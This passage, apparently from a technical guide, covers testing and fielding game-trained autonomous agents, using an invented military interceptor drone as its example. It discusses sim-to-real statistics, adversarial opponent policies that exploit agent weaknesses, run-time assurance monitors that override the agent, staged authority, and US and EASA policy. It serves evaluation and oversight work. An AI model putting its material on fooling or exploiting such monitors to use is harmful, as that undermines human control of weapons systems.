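where s_d² is the variance of the differences on the n pairs and s_f² is the variance of the N simulated scores. Say that 36 of the 50 pairs succeed both ways, 8 succeed only in simulation, 1 succeeds only in reality and 5 fail both ways. Then s_d² is 0.164 and s_f² is 0.09, so the margin is 0.11 and the interval runs from 0.65 to 0.87. Simulation alone would have given 0.90 with a margin of 0.006, which is very precise and probably wrong.

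The 50 real trials alone would have given 0.74 with a margin of 0.12, so the 10,000 simulations helped only about as much as ten extra real trials would have. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs, and a million simulations wouldn't reduce it.

### What robot tests have saved

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the method to a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects, but replaced the approximate interval above with one valid for any number of trials. The policies had learned from demonstrations instead of a game, which doesn't affect the calculation.

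For one policy, with 60 pairs of real and simulated scores and 700 extra simulations, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than an equally narrow interval would have required from real trials alone. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. A second policy had a correlation of 0.59 and a saving of over 20%. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest of this policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulated scores reflected the difficulty of the hardest position but didn't predict the smaller differences among the other three.

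The guarantee assumes that the paired and the extra situations come from the same source. In the experiment, the real objects were mostly toy kitchen items, while most of the extra simulated objects came from a public library of 3D models. The guarantee therefore holds only to the extent that the two collections are alike.

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) multiply the simulated scores by a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With unlimited simulations, the number of real trials needed is proportional to 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the paired real and simulated scores. A correlation of 0.5 reduces 100 real trials to 75, and 0.9 reduces them to 19. Badithela and colleagues warn that when there are few real trials, intervals from this kind of method can miss the true value more often than they should.

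The correlation has to be between real and simulated results on individual trials. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between real and simulated scores, but this is across the average scores for 22 combinations of robot and task. A simulator can correctly show that one task is harder than another without predicting which individual attempts will fail, so a tester can't use this figure to work out how many real trials the simulator would save.

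Scoring trials in more detail may reduce the number of real trials needed more than better simulation does. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, reports that scoring progress instead of success or failure has cut real trials by about 45%. In one comparison, 18 graded trials were as useful as 80 pass-or-fail ones. In a dogfight, the tester could record the closest approach in feet as well as whether it broke the distance limit.

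Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, propose a method that doesn't need an accurate simulator. Before each real trial, a set of randomized simulators predicts whether the score will be above or below the running average, and the trial gets more weight if the prediction is confident. They prove that this beats a plain average only when the gain in precision outweighs the bias the weights introduce.

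All of these methods still require real trials when failures are rare. If the agent succeeds on all 50 pairs in both worlds, every difference is zero, and the approximate formula gives zero uncertainty from the pairs. But the simulator could still be wrong about as many as 5.8% of situations, so these pairs are not enough to show that the agent fails less than 1% of the time.

### Choosing a few tests for many candidates

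Training usually produces many policies, and testing each one thoroughly is impractical. Sony AI's *RPOSST* (2023) describes how the company had to choose one policy from hundreds of good ones before it released its racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, to players in February 2023.

RPOSST, the method it developed, looks for a few tests that give nearly the same scores as the full set. Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, set it up as a game:

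1. Run a sample of existing policies on every test and record the results in a table.
2. One player picks a small set of tests and a weight for each.
3. The other player picks the policy whose score on the small set is furthest from its score on the full set. This player can also choose how much each test counts in the full score, since the designers may change their minds about what matters.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the error, repeat many times, and keep the set of tests with the smallest error.

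The second player gets N random combinations of policy and scoring, and the error is the average over the worst k, to avoid planning only for the single worst case.

Sony AI illustrates this with five policies and five races. One policy scores −1 on the hardest race but averages 0.4 over all five, so testing on the hardest race alone gives an error of 1.4. If the only test is a race that about half the policies win, the largest error is 0.6. The hardest race identifies the best policy but doesn't distinguish between the others, which is a problem if the best one turns out to be unsuitable.

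In the main trial, the full set was one-on-one races against 46 opponents, 43 of them trained policies and three built into the game. RPOSST cut the set to two opponents. One won about half its races, and the other was weaker but helped identify the worst and strongest policies. The results against these two gave the same top three policies as the results against all 46. Over 100 repetitions with different policies held back, RPOSST chose the same pair 90% of the time.

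When Morrill and colleagues scored a collision as −1, RPOSST and all the methods they compared it with made larger errors. A short test therefore seems to predict wins better than it predicts crashes. RPOSST's guarantee covers only new policies that resemble mixtures of those in the table, so a new training method requires a new table.

Choosing the best of many candidates can also make its failure rate look lower than it is. Suppose 100 policies each fail 10% of the time and the tester gives each 50 trials. There is a 40% chance that at least one policy has no failures, which would seem to show a failure rate below 5.8%. The short test is a good way to shortlist policies, but the tester then needs fresh trials of the chosen policy to estimate its failure rate.

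### When an opponent chooses the situation

A failure rate is an average over situations, so it is reliable only if those situations keep occurring in the same proportions. An opponent can change the proportions to exploit an agent's weaknesses, whereas weather doesn't respond to them. In the drone example, gusts on 1% of flights led to crashes on 0.2% of all flights. If the danger were an intruder's manoeuvre instead, an intruder who knew about it could use it on every flight, and the crash rate would be 20%.

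Importance sampling doesn't solve this because its weights depend on p(x), the frequency of each situation in use, and here the opponent decides that frequency. Uesato and colleagues searched aggressively for failures, but only among the starting situations their agents met in training. They then used the weights to convert the results into a failure rate for that fixed mix of situations.

An adversarial policy, trained to beat the agent, gives the missing figure. The tester should report it beside the ordinary rate, as in this invented example for a drone that intercepts intruders:

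| Entry | Ordinary use | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | Random sample of last year's weather and intruders | Intruder trained against this version of the drone |
| Evidence | 299 flights on different days, no crashes | 140 crashes in 200 fresh simulated flights |
| Result | Crash rate below 1%, with 95% confidence | Crash rate of about 70% in the simulator |
| Effort | 299 real flights | Ten training runs, 300 GPU-days in all; three found an attack |
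| How it could mislead | Next year's intruders may behave differently | A longer search might find something worse, and the attack may fail outside the simulator |

The two results shouldn't be averaged, because the 1% is an upper limit on the failure rate for a known mix of flights, while the 70% is a lower bound, within the simulator, on how often an opponent could make the agent fail. The 200 flights have to be new, since a search tends to keep attacks that succeeded partly by luck.

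The tester can still show how the overall rate depends on who turns up. If a fraction a of intruders know the attack, the crash rate is

(1 − a) × ordinary rate + a × worst case.

If the crash rate is 1%, the upper limit, against intruders who don't know the attack and 70% against those who do, the overall rate is 1.7% when one intruder in 100 knows the attack and 7.9% when one in ten does. Nobody can measure a, the share of intruders who know the attack, in advance, and it can rise quickly once an attack is known, as the spread of the ring attack on KataGo showed. A report should therefore give the overall crash rate for several values of a.

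## Deciding whether to field the agent and when to test it again

By this stage, the tester has a difference list, trial results, an estimated failure rate and perhaps an opponent that beats the agent. Someone else usually decides whether to field the agent. That person needs to know which danger each result bears on, and an assurance case sets this out.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is fit for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this drone is safe and useful for protecting this base", splits it into smaller claims that a trial could refute, and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. For a game-trained agent, it should also state which row of the difference list each smaller claim covers. Readers can then see which rows have no claim and which claims depend only on results from the training game.

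The method can fail badly if the people using it already assume the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. A long winning record could mislead a game-trained agent's developers in the same way. One safeguard is to have an outsider write the strongest reason to doubt each claim and require the developers to answer it.

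### An interceptor that passes only some claims

Suppose a military base wants to use the interceptor from the last invented example to catch small intruding drones in a net. The results below are also invented.

| Claim | Difference covered | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes on fewer than 1% of ordinary flights | Real aircraft and weather | 299 daytime flights, no crashes | Supported |
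| Catches at least 70% of ordinary intruders | Radar instead of exact positions | 50 catches in 60 flights; lower 95% limit about 73% | Supported |
| Stays inside the base | Leaving the arena only cost points | A backup system stopped all 300 deliberate attempts to leave | Supported below 1% |
| Withstands an intruder that knows its weaknesses | Fixed set of opponents | 140 crashes in 200 simulated flights | Failed |
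| Breaks off when a crewed aircraft approaches | No third aircraft in training | Broke off in 31 of 40 trials | Failed |
| Works at night | Daytime camera images only | None | Untested |

The base commander approves one version of the software for 90 days and sets conditions on its use, because a single yes or no would leave most of this information unused. The drone may fly only by day, in winds no stronger than those in the trials, and over ground closed to people. The base must also close the airspace to crewed aircraft, and an operator must confirm every target.

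Closing the airspace removes the situation in which the drone failed to break off. Closing the ground keeps a crash from killing anyone, but it doesn't make the drone any better against a well-prepared intruder. The base also has to keep its other defences, since an enemy who knows the drone's weaknesses could get past it.

Recent US policy encourages approvals of this kind for anti-drone weapons. In September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed a memo telling officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, any rejection needs a signed explanation. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Officials who have to justify a refusal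 but not an approval will tend to approve, so the conditions on an approval need to be specific enough to enforce.

### How run-time assurance works

The backup system in the third row is an example of run-time assurance, in which a separate, simpler system monitors the agent and takes over when the agent is about to break a safety limit. Since 2014, F-16s have carried a similar system for human pilots, which rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up if it is about to hit the ground.

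For the interceptor, it works like this:

1. Engineers state each limit in terms of something the drone can measure, such as its distance from the boundary.
2. Many times a second, a monitor predicts whether the backup controller could still keep the drone within the limit if the agent's next action went ahead.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, a switch blocks the action and gives control to the backup.
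4. The backup controller does something simple, such as braking and hovering.
5. The agent regains control once the drone is well inside the limit. Without this margin, control could flick back and forth several times a second.

For the boundary, the monitor has to switch before the remaining distance falls below

v × t + v²/(2a) + e,

where v is the speed towards the boundary, t is the delay before braking starts, a is the braking deceleration and e is the largest error in the measured position. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared and an error of 5 metres, the distance is 4 + 25 + 5, or 34 metres. At 30 metres per second, it is about 67 metres.

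The guarantee holds whatever the agent has learned, but it depends on the numbers in the formula. If a tailwind cuts the deceleration to 5, the drone needs 49 metres to stop, and a monitor that switches at 34 metres will let it cross the boundary.

Run-time assurance suits limits on altitude, airspace and separation, because the drone can measure all three and has a simple way to stay within them. Separation is the hardest, since the monitor also needs the other aircraft's position and an estimate of how sharply it might turn. No sensor directly measures whether a tactic is good or a target is hostile. A backup controller could block attacks on anything outside a list of approved types, but it would still rely on the system that identifies the target.

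An opponent can also exploit the backup. Gavin and Bronz's pursuers learned to pin an evader against a limit it would not cross. An intruder could similarly fly along the boundary to make the interceptor brake.

### Testing the backup system

To test the backup, the tester should replace the agent with policies that try to break the limits, including one trained only to do that. The ordinary agent may seldom come near a limit, so a thousand flights might test the backup only a few times. The trials should start from the worst positions and speeds, with wind, delayed data and failed sensors. The tester also has to count unnecessary takeovers, because a backup that brakes during every chase would make the drone useless even if it kept it safe.

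Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a simple backup controller will stay within its limits, which they can rarely do for a large neural network. But the proof covers a model of the drone, so they still need to check it against real flights.

An agent trained with the backup switched on may also never learn to avoid dangerous actions, because the backup corrects them before they do any harm. In 2022, Nathaniel Hamilton, Kyle Dunlap and colleagues trained agents on simulated control tasks with several kinds of run-time assurance, then tested them without it. Some of the agents, but not all, had come to depend on it.

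An agent's dependence on the backup matters even if the backup stays on in service. If the backup fails once in every 1,000 takeovers, an agent that needs it on 1% of flights will break a limit about once in 100,000 flights, while one that needs it on 30% will do so about once in 3,300. Developers can penalize the agent for each takeover during training. Testers should report how often takeovers happen and, in simulation, how the agent behaves with the backup switched off.

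### Giving the agent authority in stages

Even a well-tested agent should start with less authority than its users eventually want it to have. These are possible stages for the interceptor:

| Stage | The drone's authority | Condition for moving up | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow use | Recommends targets, while operators act without seeing its advice | 300 alarms without choosing a crewed aircraft | Already at the lowest stage |
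| Confirmed targets | Flies after an operator confirms the target | 299 flights without a crash | Any attempt to attack a crewed aircraft |
| Limited authority | Chooses and chases intruders in one area, while an operator can stop it | Agreed catch rate over six months, including trials with skilled opponents | Four crashes in a block of 100 flights, or one breach of the boundary |
| Wider authority | Works at other bases or at night | Fresh trials for each new condition | The same, counted separately for each base |

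The restricted approval puts the drone at the second stage. Shadow use tests the drone's choice of targets on real data. Like the recommendation-only trial for network defenders, though, it can't show how an intruder would respond.

The user has to set the conditions for sending the drone back to testing before the first flight, and those conditions trade needless retests against missed problems. If the true crash rate is 1%, a rule that sends the drone back after two crashes in 100 flights will do so by bad luck 26% of the time. Requiring four crashes cuts this to about 2%, but if the crash rate has risen to 5%, the four-crash rule will miss the problem in 26% of 100-flight blocks. Waiting for a pattern makes sense when a crash destroys only a drone, but one attack on a crewed aircraft is enough to require retesting.

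Moving the agent back to a lower stage also requires operators who can still do the job. If they haven't chosen a target themselves for a year, that stage may be more dangerous than it was at first, so they need regular practice without the agent.

On test flights, a safety pilot can take over, but a supervisor on the ground may have very little time to do so. Gavin and Bronz's simulated chases lasted at most ten seconds. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes an expected shift from humans starting actions to AI starting them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official said that a human is always involved in critical decisions. Testers could measure how much that involvement achieves by planting wrong targets, like the faults planted in military plans.

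None of these conditions will work unless somebody monitors the agent after it is fielded. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects for a report published in October 2026. Three of the ten didn't know whether their systems would be continuously monitored once in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still arrange monitoring.

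### The Pentagon's rules

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers semi-autonomous weapons and those that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Both kinds must allow people to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and must undergo realistic testing. Operators need clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

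Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Some supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, so an interceptor might avoid it but would still need testing. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop (2026), so outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are.

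The policy is also due to change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked what would offset those risks if the update shortened testing. The deadline passed in early September, and by mid-November there was no sign of a published update.

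The Department of Defense set more detailed rules in December 2024 with *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), a manual that assigns duties and sets out procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing checks whether typical users can do the job with the system under realistic conditions. Developmental testing comes earlier and helps engineers find and fix faults. For that stage, the department published advice in the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and in a companion guidebook on autonomous systems that September.

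A military service may have written test procedures but be unable to carry them out. In 2023, the US National Academies reviewed the Air Force's testing of AI-enabled systems and found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for it. They recommended testing throughout a system's life and putting a senior leader in charge of testing.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The military services run most of their own operational tests. A Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the tests and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, 2025). He said some of its work was redundant and slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the cut to save $300 million a year.

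The number of programmes on the office's oversight list then fell from 265 to 173, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Staff numbers fell proportionally more, so the number of programmes per person rose from 2.8 to 3.8. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO concluded the reductions constrain the depth and breadth of oversight.

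Opinions differ on how much harm this does. Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, said the cuts would prevent it from meeting its obligations to Congress, according to CBS News. Former officials in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. That is plausible for faults that any competent test would reveal, because the services still have their own testers. The loss of a second opinion matters more when the evidence is open to interpretation, as it is when a search fails to find a winning opponent.

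A single task force is also expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems under a plan that Hegseth announced in September 2026, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This would give testers quick access to real users, but the task force would be judging systems it also has to deploy. A Senate bill would give a new robotics command its own authority over operational tests. Congress had not agreed on the bill by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

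### How civil aviation differs

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves civil aircraft but doesn't operate them, so taking another year over an approval doesn't delay any mission of its own. For large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through trials alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Regulators therefore also examine the design and how the developer produced it.

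EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning extends this approach to learned systems. In a process EASA calls learning assurance, the applicant defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training and test data cover them, and checks the finished model against its requirements. The paper also sorts systems by how much authority they share with people and concentrates on those that assist or work with a human. It assumes that the model stops learning before approval.

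A game-trained agent fits this scheme poorly. EASA wrote the guidance mainly for systems that learn from collected data and left reinforcement learning for later work. An agent that learns by playing produces its own data, and its opponents can seek out situations missing from those data. Careful records of training would still help a military tester trace a fault, but they can't show that the agent will withstand a new opponent.

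The Pentagon's directive puts more weight on realistic trials and human control over force, while EASA asks for more evidence about how the model came to behave as it does. The interceptor would benefit from both approaches. Defining the operating conditions, as EASA asks, would have exposed the lack of night images before any flight. But civil certification has little reason to include a test like the trained intruder.

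### Changes that call for new tests

Directive 3000.09 requires new testing after changes to a weapon, including changes made by machine learning. Hegseth's anti-drone memo is more permissive. According to the department's release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted in *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk".

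This avoids wasted work when two bases buy the same drone for the same job. Retraining is harder to classify because it may change any of the drone's behaviour while leaving its appearance and parts the same. A new enemy tactic is even harder to classify. It can make last month's results useless without any change to the drone, and the release doesn't make clear whether it would count as a material change.

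The tester also has to know when the agent has changed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says departments must ensure that, without prior approval, nobody can modify an AI system that US forces depend on. If they enforce this, a supplier can't quietly replace the version that passed the trials.

An assurance case helps the tester choose which old tests to repeat, because every claim already has its evidence and assumptions attached. The tester marks the assumptions that the change affects and follows them to the claims:

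| Change | Tests to repeat first | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | All claims about the agent's behaviour, starting with past failures, and a new search for opponents that beat it | Tests of the backup with deliberately bad policies |
| New camera or radar | Paired runs, choice of target, and backup tests that use the sensor | Strength within the game, if the policy is frozen |
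| New computer on board | Replays of identical scenarios, and checks for delay | Most results, if the replays match |
| New opponent tactic | Flights against that tactic, then a search for variants | Crash rate against opponents who don't use it |
| New base | Boundary, airspace and local weather | Results that don't depend on the location |

After retraining, the tester should run the old and new policies from the same starting positions and inspect every case that got worse, because the average score can stay the same even when new failures appear. Suppose each policy succeeds from 950 of 1,000 starting positions, but the new one fails from 40 where the old one succeeded and succeeds from 40 where the old one failed. The 40 new failures might all involve a crewed aircraft, and the average wouldn't show it.

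Like the novelty trials, the repeated test set needs some new tests each time, or developers will gradually train the agent to pass it. Some can be drawn at random from recent use, and others can come from a new search for an opponent.

### Fast updates or stable evidence

The case for updating quickly is strongest when an opponent is learning. A frozen agent gives enemies time to find a weakness and share it, as players did with the ring attack. DOT&E (2024) itself argued in a talk that the advantage in future conflicts will go to whichever side can fix and improve its software most quickly and reliably. Hegseth went further in a speech quoted by KJZZ, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". In his anti-drone memo, he tells commanders to weigh delay as a risk in its own right.

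On the other hand, every retrained version starts with almost no flight record. If the interceptor gets a new policy each month and makes 50 test flights a month, a month without a crash shows only that the current version's crash rate is below 5.8%. No version makes enough flights to support the 1% claim, however many years the interceptor flies. Frequent updates can also bring back old faults or create new ones. The nine rounds of attack and defence made KataGo better against the attackers it had already faced but weaker in ordinary play.

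Both arguments have merit, and the better choice depends on how many opponents know the weakness. If one intruder in ten knows the attack, the approved interceptor's overall crash rate is up to 7.9%. An update that blocks the attack and has made 50 flights without a crash, some of them against that attack, probably has a crash rate below 5.8%, so fielding it early makes sense. If only one intruder in 100 knows the attack, the approved version's rate is at most 1.7%, and the base should keep using that version while the update makes more flights.

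That comparison assumes that the update hasn't introduced a worse weakness, which 50 flights can't rule out. The base can limit the damage by putting the new policy on a few drones first, keeping the old version ready to reload, and leaving the backup system unchanged so that its earlier test results still apply. It should also return the updated drones to operator-confirmed targets, even if the old version had qualified for more authority.
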